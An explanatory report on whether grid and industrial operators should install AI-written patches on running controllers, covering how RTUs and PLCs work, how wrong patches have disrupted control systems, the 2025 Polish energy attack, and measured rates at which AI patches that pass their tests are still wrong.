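# Authorising AI-written patches on live industrial and power-grid control systems

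## Control systems, patches and who may change them

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as substation breakers, waterworks pumps or turbine valves. A patch is a software change that removes a flaw, often one that an attacker could use. Office computers install patches every few weeks and restart overnight with little disruption. OT equipment runs for decades, much of it around the clock, and a restart can leave operators unable to see or control a physical process until it finishes. During 2026 AI systems became very good at finding software flaws, and they now write patches too. The people who run grids and plants therefore have to decide whether to allow AI-written patches on running controllers.

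### From the breaker to the screen and back

A utility runs its substations through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which lets operators monitor and control equipment at many sites from one place. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual layout. A control centre houses a control server and the operators' screens. Each substation has a remote terminal unit (RTU), a small rugged computer wired to the equipment around it. Radio, fibre or telephone lines connect the control centre to the RTUs.

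An instrument transformer steps the current in a transmission line down from perhaps a thousand amperes to a few, which electronics can handle. The RTU samples this smaller current, converts it to a number and stores it. In many substations, a protection relay does the measuring and the RTU collects the number from the relay. The control server polls its RTUs at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples). When a poll arrives, code in the RTU called the message parser decodes the incoming bytes to determine which values the server requested. The RTU sends them, the server compares them with its alarm limits, and the figure on the operator's screen changes.

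A command travels the other way. The operator picks a breaker on the screen and orders it to open. The server sends a message, the parser extracts the breaker's number and the action, and the RTU closes an output contact. That contact energises a coil, which releases the breaker's mechanism. A small switch on the breaker moves with it, the RTU reads the new position as an input, and the screen shows "open" after a later poll. Until then the operator knows only that the order went out. Polls and commands both pass through the parser, so anyone who can get a message to the RTU can reach a flaw in the parser.

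### The controller's cycle

A controller is any field device that runs control code. Controllers include remote terminal units (RTUs), protection relays and programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which run pumps, conveyors and much else in industry.

A typical PLC runs its program as a loop. It copies all its inputs into memory, runs the control logic on that copy, writes the results to its outputs, spends a little time on communication and self-checks, and starts again. Each pass has a time limit, say 50 milliseconds when a normal pass takes 20. A timer called a watchdog restarts with every pass, and if it reaches the limit, the controller stops the program and puts its outputs into a preset state, usually off, which may stop a pump or close a valve. Even a delay too short to trip the watchdog can do damage, because the controller then acts on an old measurement and a fast process may have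 changed since. According to NIST, control loop cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

Timing is therefore part of correctness here. Adding one comparison takes almost no extra time, but a patch that adds a slow search through memory may give the right answer every time and still push the busiest passes over the limit. Tests that check only the answers will not detect the overrun.

Protection relays and safety instrumented systems work independently of ordinary control. A protection relay measures current and voltage and signals a breaker to open when it detects a short circuit, typically within tens of milliseconds, long before a person could react. It runs its own program and needs no instruction from the control centre, so a line stays protected while the RTU beside it restarts. A safety instrumented system in a refinery or chemical plant has its own sensors, logic and valves,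 and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit, whatever the main controller is doing. NIST lists interference with equipment protection as a danger to costly machines, and interference with safety systems as a danger to human life. A patch for either device deserves more suspicion than a patch for an RTU, because these devices are supposed to work when the others fail.

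### Four things that people call a patch

"Patching the control system" can mean changing any of four layers, which differ in who can write the change and what stops during installation.

| What changes | Example | Who usually writes the change | What pauses during installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server operating system | Windows or Linux on the control server | The operating system's maker | One server; a standby can often take over |
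| SCADA software | The program that polls RTUs and draws the screens | The SCADA vendor | Central view and command, unless a standby takes over |
| Controller firmware | The RTU's built-in code, message parser included | The device's vendor | The device itself |
| Control logic | A rule that blocks an earthing switch while the line is live | The owner's engineers or a contractor | The function concerned, though some controllers accept changes while running |

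Firmware and control logic are easy to confuse because they run in the same device. Firmware is the same in every unit of a given model and version, at every customer, but control logic is specific to one site. A vendor can therefore test new firmware thoroughly without ever running it with a particular utility's logic.

*You Can't Patch a Running Plant* (2026), by Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger of the OT security firm infraone, points out that owners live with a vendor's firmware for 15 to 30 years and cannot see its source code. Vendors no longer support part of the installed base. An AI system works best with source code, so an AI-written firmware patch will most naturally come from the vendor or from someone the vendor has given access to the code.

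### The ordinary path, and why it takes months

The vendor confirms the flaw, writes and tests new firmware, and issues it with an advisory. The asset owner (the utility or plant company) works out which of its sites have the affected model and version, then tests the patch. NIST advises owners to install security patches as quickly as possible after testing them under field conditions, which means with their own logic, settings and neighbouring devices. After testing, the owner waits for a maintenance window, an agreed period when the equipment may stop. A crew or contractor then installs the patch and checks that measurements and commands work again.

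Waiting for a maintenance window can be the longest part of patching. Solsona Zea and colleagues describe windows that come months apart or only at the annual shutdown. Their firm sells the hardening work they recommend in place of many patches, so they have some interest in making patching look hard. But the trade magazine POWER also reports gaps of months or years between the discovery of a flaw and its patch, which it attributes to planned outages, vendor coordination and regulatory approval. Hitachi (2026), which makes control systems, likewise says that infrastructure cannot tolerate long downtime and that shutdowns for patching are difficult.

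People also slow the path down, mostly for good reasons. The control-room operator runs the grid minute by minute and knows whether tonight, with a storm coming and another line already out, is a bad night to lose monitoring of a substation. The protection engineer, or in a plant the process engineer, knows what each device must do when something goes wrong and whether a change could affect that. The vendor knows the code, and the owner answers for the outcome. The regulator sets rules for how owners control and record changes. Governments sometimes set deadlines too, including three-day ones that, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), control systems cannot meet. Solsona Zea and colleagues write that in most plants, operations, safety and maintenance must all sign off before anybody touches a system, and often quality and compliance staff must too.

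### What an autonomous patching system does

An autonomous patching system is an AI system that finds a flaw or is given one, writes a patch and tests it, without a person directing each step. Details vary by product, but the process is roughly as follows, using an invented flaw in a message parser as the example.

1. The system reads the source code and maps the parts that handle data from outside. A message parser comes high on that list.
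2. It searches those parts for faults. Suppose every message begins with a number that gives its length, and the parser copies that many bytes into a space with room for 256. A message that declares 4,000 would overwrite whatever lies next in memory.
3. It builds such a message, sends it to a test copy of the program and records the crash. Engineers call this a proof of concept, and it weeds out many false alarms.
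4. It writes a change: here, a line that rejects messages longer than the space allows.
5. It compiles the program, sends the hostile message again and runs whatever other tests exist. If one fails, it rewrites the change and repeats the tests.
6. It assembles a report. For one such service, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source* lists the contents as details of the flaw, the proof of concept and a proposed patch.

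The result is a plausible patch, meaning one that passes every automated check applied to it, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the new line also rejects valid messages of exactly 256 bytes, and no test includes one. The patch would pass every check, but the remote terminal unit would silently drop some legitimate commands. Some plausible patches are wrong, and the fraction depends heavily on the tests.

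### Who uses such systems, and who checks the patches

The best-documented programme is Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. It gave vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back from general release. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had by then used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws.

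That update describes the review process for open-source code in some detail. Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduces each flaw and reassesses its severity. The maintainers, often volunteers, then design the patch. Some maintainers asked for the raw findings instead, and Anthropic sent them 1,129. This human work is slow. Of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic estimated it had disclosed, 75 had patches, partly because the customary 90-day disclosure period had only just begun. Matters had not improved much by the autumn, when VulnCheck, a security vendor, calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer five months into the project. VulnCheck also quoted Anthropic's statement that human triage and review set the pace.

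Companies that repair their own code patch faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, Anthropic counted over 2,100 flaws patched with its Claude Opus 4.7 model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations were joining the project, including some in power and water, and reported that many partners now used Mythos Preview to write patches. It does not say who checks those patches before they ship, though presumably each partner's engineers do.

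By October, Anthropic had dropped one human check with the launch of OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the service sends its findings and suggested fixes to maintainers without prior human review. In a trial of 97 serious findings, human reviewers confirmed 85, marked 11 as duplicates and rejected one, according to Punto Informatico. That is an impressive record for finding flaws, but a correct finding can still come with a wrong fix, which the maintainer has to catch.

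OT came late to all this. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) quoted an unnamed source on the irritation in the industry. Access has widened a good deal since then:

- Duke Energy and other US utilities have had Anthropic's tools since late summer and use them to look for flaws, according to Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026).
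- Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider verification programme in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes its top tier, for organisations with authority to test power grids and similar high-risk systems.
- OpenAI's Daybreak for America programme offers models to electricity and water providers, as Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported.
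- Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant, according to Anthropic.

The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic (2026) opened on October 8, is the programme closest to the controllers themselves. It supplies models, on-site engineers and threat research to firms that operators already rely on, including Hitachi, Rockwell Automation and the OT security company Dragos. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, notes that operators often cannot take control systems offline to patch them, so known flaws stay open for years. Anthropic says several partners already fix flaws with Claude and help customers do the same. Sabin adds that it is unclear how fixes will be tested and deployed without disrupting utilities.

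None of these accounts describes an AI-written patch being installed on a running controller, so they give managers no public precedent to cite. It may still have happened, since "fixing flaws in customers' systems" could cover anything from a web server to a relay, and neither utilities nor vendors have much reason to advertise it. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in several countries still described language models as typically used in business networks, perhaps on data exported from OT, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). RTUs and PLCs sit several layers below those networks, next to the field equipment.

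### An invented case: eighty substations

In this invented example, a utility runs a transmission network with 80 substations, each with one RTU of the same model. Someone has found a flaw in the RTUs' message parser. The vendor, the only party with the source code, has used an AI system to write a firmware patch. The patch has passed every automated check, and the vendor now offers it to the utility.

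Installing the patch requires a 90-second restart. If the control server polls every 5 seconds, the operator misses about 18 readings from that substation and cannot open or close a breaker there remotely, though the protection relays keep working. The 80 restarts take two hours if done one after another, not counting travel or checks. Restarting everything at once would take only 90 seconds, but the control room could not monitor or control any substation during that time.

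## How a wrong patch harms a running plant or grid

Engineers who run control systems often object that a wrong patch can do as much harm as the flaw it should fix. In the invented utility, an attacker who exploits the parser flaw could crash an RTU, leaving the operator unable to monitor that substation. A patch that keeps the RTU from starting would have the same result. But the attacker might also take over the RTU and open breakers, which a botched patch is unlikely to do. Whether the objection holds depends on how patches fail and what failed updates have done in practice. There is a fair amount of evidence on both, nearly all of it from before AI systems wrote patches.

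Much of the evidence from power grids comes from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* summarises incidents without naming the utilities. NERC picks instructive incidents, and updates that went well do not appear, so the guide can show how updates fail and how long the trouble lasts, but not how often they fail. The years given below for its cases are those of NERC's reports.

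### The device does not restart

A firmware update replaces the code that a device loads when it starts. If the new code crashes early, for example because the file is damaged or was built for a slightly different hardware version, the device resets, loads the same code and crashes again, which engineers call a reboot loop. The device usually cannot accept a correction over the network, because it crashes before the network code runs, so somebody has to travel to the device to fix it.

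This failure is at least visible quickly. In the invented case, a restart takes 90 seconds, so something is wrong with an RTU that still does not answer polls after five minutes. If all 80 RTUs failed this way and the utility had five crews, each needing four hours per site including travel (more invented numbers), the crews would need 64 hours of continuous work to restore every substation.

The biggest real case hit ordinary Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its Falcon sensor, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a rule format with 21 fields, for which the sensor's code supplied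 only 20 values. In testing, and in the first several sets of rules that customers received, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. One of the July rules had a real condition in that field, so the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. An automated validator had passed the file because it checked the rules as if the sensor supplied 21 values.

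This update was configuration data rather than a patch, but it failed just as a wrong but plausible patch would. CrowdStrike had not released it in stages, and within hours it triggered a bug that stopped millions of computers. Yet CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* reports that an attacker could not have used the bug to run code or gain extra privileges. Many machines were back within hours, and about 99% of sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

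Most of those machines were presumably office computers and ordinary servers. In a utility, a crash of this kind can take out control servers and operators' screens, which often run Windows, while RTUs and relays keep working. A bad firmware update can do the reverse, leaving the control room working but unable to communicate with equipment in the field.

Some controllers never recover. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reported that researchers at the security firm Forescout left a PLC unusable during an AI-assisted experiment in 2026.

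### The cycle overruns its time limit

A patch can slow a controller enough to trip its watchdog, and the extra work usually varies from pass to pass. A parser that checks each message more thoroughly adds almost no time when there are few messages. During a storm, breakers trip and reclose and many alarms arrive at once, so the same check may push the busiest passes over the watchdog's time limit.

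An RTU whose watchdog trips might restart, disappear from the operator's screen for 90 seconds, come back, and restart again. This looks much like a bad radio link, so technicians could spend days working on the antenna before anyone suspected the firmware.

A similar failure has happened on control-centre servers. The main software of a grid control centre is its energy management system (EMS), which combines SCADA with programs that calculate the state of the whole network. NERC's *Loss of Energy Management System Functionality due to Server Resource Deadlock* (2022) describes an EMS whose servers ran an antivirus program with a hidden flaw. Certain new malware signatures, delivered in routine updates, triggered the flaw, and the servers locked up, leaving operators without the EMS. The utility's test servers had not shown the problem because they read and wrote far fewer files than the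 live ones.

The same thing could easily happen with an RTU patch. A test bench with one RTU, a few inputs and light, regular polling will not reproduce the load during the worst ten minutes of a storm unless someone deliberately simulates it.

### Stored values and settings disappear

Controllers keep information between restarts, such as network addresses, alarm limits and the ratio that converts a small measured current back into the real one. New firmware may store these values in a different order or format. It may then misread the old values, or fail to read them and revert to factory defaults. An RTU that lost this ratio might report 5 amperes on a line carrying 1,000. An overload alarm would not sound, because 5 amperes is a valid reading.

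*Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008), which draws on the plant's filing with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that a software update led to a reactor shutdown at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed the update on a single computer on the plant's business network that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems. The update was meant to synchronise data between the two systems, but when the computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing values as a drop in the water that cools the fuel and shut down Unit 2 for 48 hours. A Southern Company spokeswoman quoted in the article said that the emergency systems worked as designed and that safety was never at risk.

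The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its account fits how a safety system should work, which is to treat missing data as a sign of danger. The unit's output was lost for two days because of a change to a machine that nobody would have called a controller. An owner who checks only the device being patched would miss this kind of failure, because the fault reached the unit over a data link.

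### The control room loses sight of the site

The control server and the remote terminal unit (RTU) must agree on the format of every message, and a parser patch changes how one of them reads those messages. Suppose a patch wrongly rejects valid messages of exactly 256 bytes. A small substation may never receive a message that long, but at a large one, where the server asks for many values at once, every poll might be that length. A utility that tried the patch at a small site first would see nothing wrong until it patched the large ones.

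If the SCADA system marks values as out of date when polls fail, the operator knows within seconds. If it keeps showing the last good values, the operator may go on believing they are current.

Software changes have several times left control rooms unable to monitor their equipment. In a 2017 report, NERC describes a utility that was testing updated authentication software, which checks who may log in, at its backup control centre. Polling of the RTUs stopped, the data link to neighbouring control centres went down, and the utility had no remote monitoring or control for 51 minutes. In a 2016 case, a scheduled firewall patch broke a transmission owner's data links to several other organisations. The table compares the 51-minute loss with other losses of monitoring, control or communication in the same report.

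| Cause | Year of report | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Update to authentication software | 2017 | 51 minutes |
| Maintenance staff switch off telecom equipment by mistake | 2017 | 50 minutes |
| One command to about 300 breakers crashes the SCADA software | 2016 | 67 minutes |
| A temporary backup power supply fails | 2015 | 50 minutes |
| An automatic recovery process restarts every server and workstation | 2015 | 47 minutes |
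| An attacker exploits a firewall flaw and makes the devices reboot | 2019 | Under 5 minutes each time |

The update outage lasted about as long as those from human error and broken hardware, and far longer than each interruption the attacker caused. The six cases give some support to the engineers' objection, though they are too few to generalise from, and the 2019 attacker reached only a low-impact control centre and some generation sites. Fixing a firewall flaw like the 2019 one with an update that went as badly as the 2017 one would have caused more disruption than it prevented, at least on that day.

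Losing the view of the grid does not by itself cause a blackout, and the utility can send people to its substations to phone in readings. But NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) warns that the loss leaves staff and automatic controls less able to foresee problems and act before they occur. The harm from an hour without the view depends on what else happens during that hour.

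The loss can also come long after installation. In a case NERC reported in 2018, a firmware error made a firewall stop passing traffic after it had run for a certain time. The standby did not take over properly, and communication with RTUs kept failing. Any test shorter than that running time would have missed the error.

### Behaviour changes that show only during a fault

Some code acts only when something has gone wrong on the grid. A protection relay measures current all day, but the part of its program that trips the breaker may act only once in several years. If a patch lengthens a timer or alters a filter in that part, an operator could not notice the change, because the relay restarts and its readings look normal. The harm may appear only months later, when a tree falls on the line and the relay trips the breaker too late, or when a fault on the neighbouring line makes it trip a breaker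 that should have stayed closed.

Silent errors can follow software changes. According to a 2022 NERC summary, a utility loaded a new model of its network, and a software problem then affected its state estimator, the program that works out conditions across the grid from available measurements. The estimator kept producing answers from measurements that had stopped updating. In a 2023 case, a scheduled quarterly update introduced an error into another utility's model, and its automatic generation control, which adjusts power stations to keep supply and demand in balance, sent them invalid instructions. This update led to wrong commands as well as a loss of information, so attackers are not the only cause of false commands.

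Neither case involved a relay. The nearest evidence of the harm a silent relay failure could do is a 2020 report in which NERC mentions no update. Communications equipment at a substation shut itself down within milliseconds of a fault, and neither the primary nor the backup protection cleared the fault. It lasted more than four minutes, although the relays should have cleared it almost at once. A patch that introduced a defect into the tripping code could have the same effect.

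Restarting a relay also carries a risk that restarting an RTU mostly does not. NERC warned in 2022 that relays can operate when they should not during a restart, which may open a breaker on a healthy line. That would be much worse than the 90 seconds without visibility in the invented case.

### The backup fails as well

Utilities install important equipment in pairs so that one unit can take over when the other breaks. This works well against worn-out power supplies and failing disks, which rarely affect both units on the same day, but it does little against a software error present in both. When several devices, including backups, fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

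In a 2020 case, a utility with two fully redundant control centres made its weekly update to the automatic generation control software. A critical task stopped at one centre and, four minutes later, at the other. Until staff fixed it, the utility could not set generation schedules or automatically calculate the mismatch between supply and demand. NERC attributes the failure to one modified line of code. The hypothetical AI-written fix, which adds a single length check, is about the same size.

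A fault can also disable both devices in a redundant pair without anybody noticing. NERC reported in 2015 that two redundant devices in an automatic grid-protection scheme had failed from the same kind of firmware memory error. A mistake on a wiring diagram had left their failure alarms disconnected, so the utility believed both were working.

Energy Policy Update's *NERC issues cyberattack lessons learned report* (2019) dates the attack on the firewalls to 5 March 2019. Duo's *Attack on power utility highlights need for layered defense* explains that sites with a redundant pair of firewalls had no disruption, because the second firewall kept working while the first rebooted. But if both firewalls had received the same defective firmware, the second might have failed in the same way as the first.

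A defect in shared software can also affect several companies. In 2022 NERC described several utilities that had lost their EMS while loading a new database, and all of them used the same vendor's system. In the invented case, a defect in the new firmware would reach the vendor's other customers as well as the utility's 80 RTUs.

### Poland, December 2025

An attacker can use the update mechanism directly. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes an attack on 29 December 2025 that damaged equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. Most of the sites had Hitachi RTUs in their substations. The attackers logged in with a default account that had permission to change firmware, then uploaded a corrupted file. The processors met an invalid instruction at the start of the program and went into a reboot loop, as in the first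 failure described above.

The grid operators lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating and the national grid stayed stable. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation too, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid that day. The agency attributes the attack to a group linked to Russia's FSB security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed to a different group, with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026).

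Missing updates played a part in Poland, so the case shows the risk of skipping firmware updates as well as the risk of installing them. From version 13.2.1, Hitachi's firmware could check the digital signature of an incoming file, but owners had to switch the feature on, and none of the affected sites that had it had done so. Attackers could also bypass the check through a flaw that was not fixed until version 13.7.7, and the newest version found at the farms was 13.5.2. An owner who had installed version 13.7.7 and switched on the check would probably have kept the corrupted file out.

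CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) describes an attack the same morning on a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. The attackers put the plant's PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Operators reset the controllers, reloaded the control logic from backups and restarted the plant. The outage was short, and customers kept their heat and electricity.

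Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, and staff at first assumed one of them had made a mistake. The staff reported the event for information only. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it already knew of the others.

### How far the comparison holds

A stopped turbine looks the same whether an intruder, a contractor or new firmware stopped it, and the plant loses the same production. Similarly, the Polish farms and a utility with a failed RTU patch would both lose remote monitoring and control while power kept flowing.

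Both kinds of harm also depend on trusted access. An RTU accepts new firmware from anyone who logs in with the right account, and the tool that delivers patches needs such an account on every device. Langner, an OT security firm, argues that automated rollout turns a risk that one local team can manage into one that could stop a large company's operations worldwide, and that a compromised rollout system could distribute malicious firmware as efficiently as it distributes patches. Langner has a commercial interest in this argument, since its own product deliberately makes no changes to equipment. But the accidental CrowdStrike outage and the deliberate Polish attack both support it.

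The biggest difference between the attack in Poland and a faulty patch is timing. The attackers struck in freezing weather and snowstorms, shortly before New Year's Eve, after exploring the heat and power plant's network for a week. An owner installs a patch in a maintenance window they choose, with the vendor's number at hand and a crew already watching if the RTU fails to restart.

Attackers can also combine failures and obstruct repairs. At the wind and solar farms, they damaged the RTUs. They also reset the serial converters that connect older equipment to the network, changed the converters' passwords and gave them unreachable addresses. At two sites, they also disabled protection relays. At the heat and power plant, they were still inside the network when staff began the recovery. A wrong patch normally breaks one kind of device in one way, and no attacker is interfering with the repairs.

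An unpatched security flaw does no damage until somebody exploits it, but missing patches can also cause more ordinary problems. *Why patch management is ALSO REQUIRED in ICS infrastructure* (Santander Pelaez, 2015) describes a water system whose operators lost readings from all their RTUs and then the ability to send commands. Somebody or something had changed entries in the Windows directory that the servers relied on. Investigators could not tell which entries because a known bug had kept that detail out of the logs, and nobody had installed the patch for it in the previous six months.

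The engineers are right that a wrong patch can disrupt monitoring and control as much as an attack, and sometimes it has disrupted them more. They are mostly wrong about deliberate damage to a grid, because an attacker can choose the worst hour and break several layers of equipment together. In the invented case, restarting one RTU on a calm weekday puts one substation's remote control at risk for a few hours, while an attacker who could reach the parser flaw might take out all 80 during an ice storm. The utility would lose most of the advantage of choosing when and where to take that risk if it installed the patch everywhere in one night. It would also lose it if the patch contained a timing error that appeared only under storm traffic, since all 80 RTUs might then fail in the same storm.

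## How often patches that pass their tests are wrong

The utility in the invented case needs to know how likely its patch is to be wrong even though it passed every automated check. In the largest recent hand review, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), about 20% of passing patches were wrong for the best of ten AI coding set-ups and about 40% for the weakest. One in five is a sensible starting figure for an approver, but it comes from open-source programs with existing tests, and the rate for an RTU could be higher or lower.

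### Three kinds of wrong patch

A wrong patch can leave the flaw reachable, break a function that somebody needs, or add a new flaw. A patch for the invented parser flaw could fail in any of these ways:

- The flaw remains reachable. The patch checks the length of polls, but commands go through a second function with the same mistake. The test message was a poll, so the patch passes.
- A needed function breaks. As in the earlier example, the patch also rejects valid messages of exactly 256 bytes.
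- A new flaw appears. The patch rejects long messages but never releases the memory it reserved for them. Each one uses up a little more, and after some weeks the RTU runs out.

A patch can leave the old flaw in place and also add a new one, so 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* has a separate category for patches that do both.

On a controller, a broken function usually matters most, because it does harm without an attacker as soon as the process needs that function, at every site with the new firmware. If the patch leaves the original flaw reachable, the utility is about as exposed as before and has restarted the RTU for nothing. That becomes serious if the utility believes the flaw is gone and relaxes its other defences, such as a firewall rule that blocks messages from unknown senders to the RTU. A new flaw may or may not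 need an attacker to do harm. A memory leak will eventually stop the RTU by itself, while a new hole in the parser does nothing until an attacker finds it.

On a public web server, a patch that leaves the vulnerability open is often worse than one that breaks a working function, because attackers probe the server all day and a customer can resend a dropped request. Most people who study AI-written patches have a background in that kind of system, so an owner of control systems should look at what kinds of error they found as well as how many.

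### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Most of the hand-checked evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the contest using the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalists. In the final, each team's system worked for about 143 hours without human help, with $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. They invented most of the flaws so that no model could have seen the fixes in training.

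A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw and three to six for a patch, and later submissions earned fewer points. The organisers ran each patch against the triggering inputs that all the teams had found, and people read the patches afterwards. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score only mildly, so a team that was right half the time on a project lost 6% of its points there. The rules therefore encouraged teams to submit patches they had doubts about, while a vendor of protection relays would have good reason not to.

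DARPA's August 2025 *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports 70 known flaws. Together, the teams found 54 of them and patched 43, averaging 45 minutes per patch. Zhang and colleagues use a set of 63 flaws.

Accuracy varied widely between teams. The winning system, ATLANTIS, got 31 of 37 patches right after the organisers removed duplicates. Buttercup, from the security firm Trail of Bits, got 19 of 24 right. Two other teams were right less than a third of the time, mainly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two projects. All 11 patches from the Shellphish team were correct. Its system ran each patched program on many varied inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch, but Zhang and colleagues think the perfect record was also partly due to which flaws it happened to patch.

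### What the reviewers found

Zhang and colleagues then tested two simpler tools on the same 63 flaws under controlled laboratory conditions. The tools were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and MultiRetrieval, a small patching agent taken from ATLANTIS. Both used a Claude model from early 2025. For each flaw, they received an input that triggered it and the resulting crash report, and had several attempts at a patch. A patch passed if the program compiled, the input no longer triggered the flaw and the project's functional tests succeeded. Two experts then read the patches that passed.

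Claude Code produced patches that passed their tests for 53 flaws, but 20 of those patches were wrong (38%). For MultiRetrieval, 26 of 57 were wrong (46%). Many of the reviewers came from teams that had competed, including the one that built MultiRetrieval, so they were at least willing to judge their own tool's patches wrong.

Some of these patches left the flaw reachable. In Mongoose, a small networking library, the crash reports named the original source files, but the compiler used a merged copy of them. The tools repaired the named files and missed the copy. In other cases, the tools stopped the crash where it occurred, although the mistake was elsewhere in the program.

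Other patches broke a function. A patch for an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges of pictures the wrong colour. A patch for an archive program stopped it from writing files outside the chosen folder but also rewrote harmless links inside the archive. The functional tests did not check for either of these faults.

Some patches also introduced new flaws. A patch for systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, removed a line that released memory, causing a leak. Desktop computers restart often enough to hide a small leak, but an RTU might run for years between restarts. If the invented utility restarted all 80 of its RTUs on the same night, they could run out of memory at around the same time.

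The example closest to the invented flaw comes from Wireshark, a program that decodes network messages. Its code stores both the length stated in a message and the length received. An attacker controls the stated length, but several patches treated it as reliable, and Team Atlanta's review found the newer tools still making this mistake in 2026. A second Wireshark flaw involved a control protocol for industrial cameras. Control protocols have many specific conventions, and the tools lacked knowledge of one that a correct fix required, the fixed memory addresses through which such cameras identify themselves.

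### The eleven uncredited patches

Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *ATLANTIS*, their team's own account of the contest, that their system produced plausible patches for 42 flaws and that the organisers credited 31 of them after manual inspection. The other 11, about 26%, received no credit. The organisers did not disclose their detailed findings, so the team could not tell at that point which patches had failed or why.

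*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same people, gives a likely explanation. It describes the part of ATLANTIS that wrote the patches, which runs several different AI agents and takes the first patch that passes the checks. The team went through its 42 patches by hand and sorted them by the flaw each addressed.

| Flaw | Plausible patches | Wrong | Share wrong |
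|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the organisers | 28 | 1 | 4% |
| Not planned by anyone | 14 | 10 | 71% |

The unplanned flaws were either genuine, previously unknown bugs or ones the organisers had introduced by accident while planting others. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the organisers having written functional tests with the planted flaws in mind, while nobody had written such tests for the unplanned ones. Without these tests, a wrong patch can easily pass. In one case, a program crashed when it read certain malformed data, so the agent wrapped the reading step in code that caught the error and returned nothing. This stopped the crash but left the faulty reading code unchanged. An RTU patched like this might silently ignore a command.

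The split matters more to an approver than the 26% does. The flaw in the invented RTU is also unplanned, and nobody wrote tests with it in mind. The vendor's position is closer to the first row of the table if it has thorough tests for the message protocol, and closer to the second if it has little beyond the hostile message itself. Fourteen patches are too few to treat 71% as a general rate, but the gap between the rows is too wide to attribute to chance.

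The 26% probably overstates ATLANTIS's error rate. The organisers counted six wrong patches, not eleven, and the other five were probably duplicates, which would put the error rate at 16% (6 of 37). Neither percentage measures how much harm the wrong patches would have done, since a wrong colour at the edge of a picture counts the same as a hole that an attacker can still use.

### Newer models and stricter tests

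Models improved quickly after the contest. In February 2026, Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of model and coding tool on the same 63 flaws and checked all 630 results by hand. The best combination fixed about 45 flaws correctly, and about 20% of its patches that passed the tests were wrong. Claude Code with the 2025 model had fixed 33 correctly, and 38% of its passing patches were wrong. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of tool.

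The reviewers found 145 wrong patches and counted what was wrong with each. Some had more than one problem, so the counts add up to more than 145.

| Problem | Times found | Kind of wrong patch |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 | Needed function breaks |
| Treats the symptom and leaves the cause | 38 | Flaw remains reachable |
| Adds a check that is too weak or incomplete | 28 | Flaw remains reachable |
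| Relies on a function or value it should not trust | 15 | Flaw remains reachable |
| Chooses the wrong kind of defence | 15 | Flaw remains reachable |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | Unclear |

The last column is a rough grouping that Team Atlanta did not make. In total, flaws that remained reachable outnumber broken functions, but broken behaviour was the most common single problem and should worry a controller's owner most. In a typical case, an agent correctly added a check for missing data, but its patch made the function return early and skip work that the rest of the program depended on.

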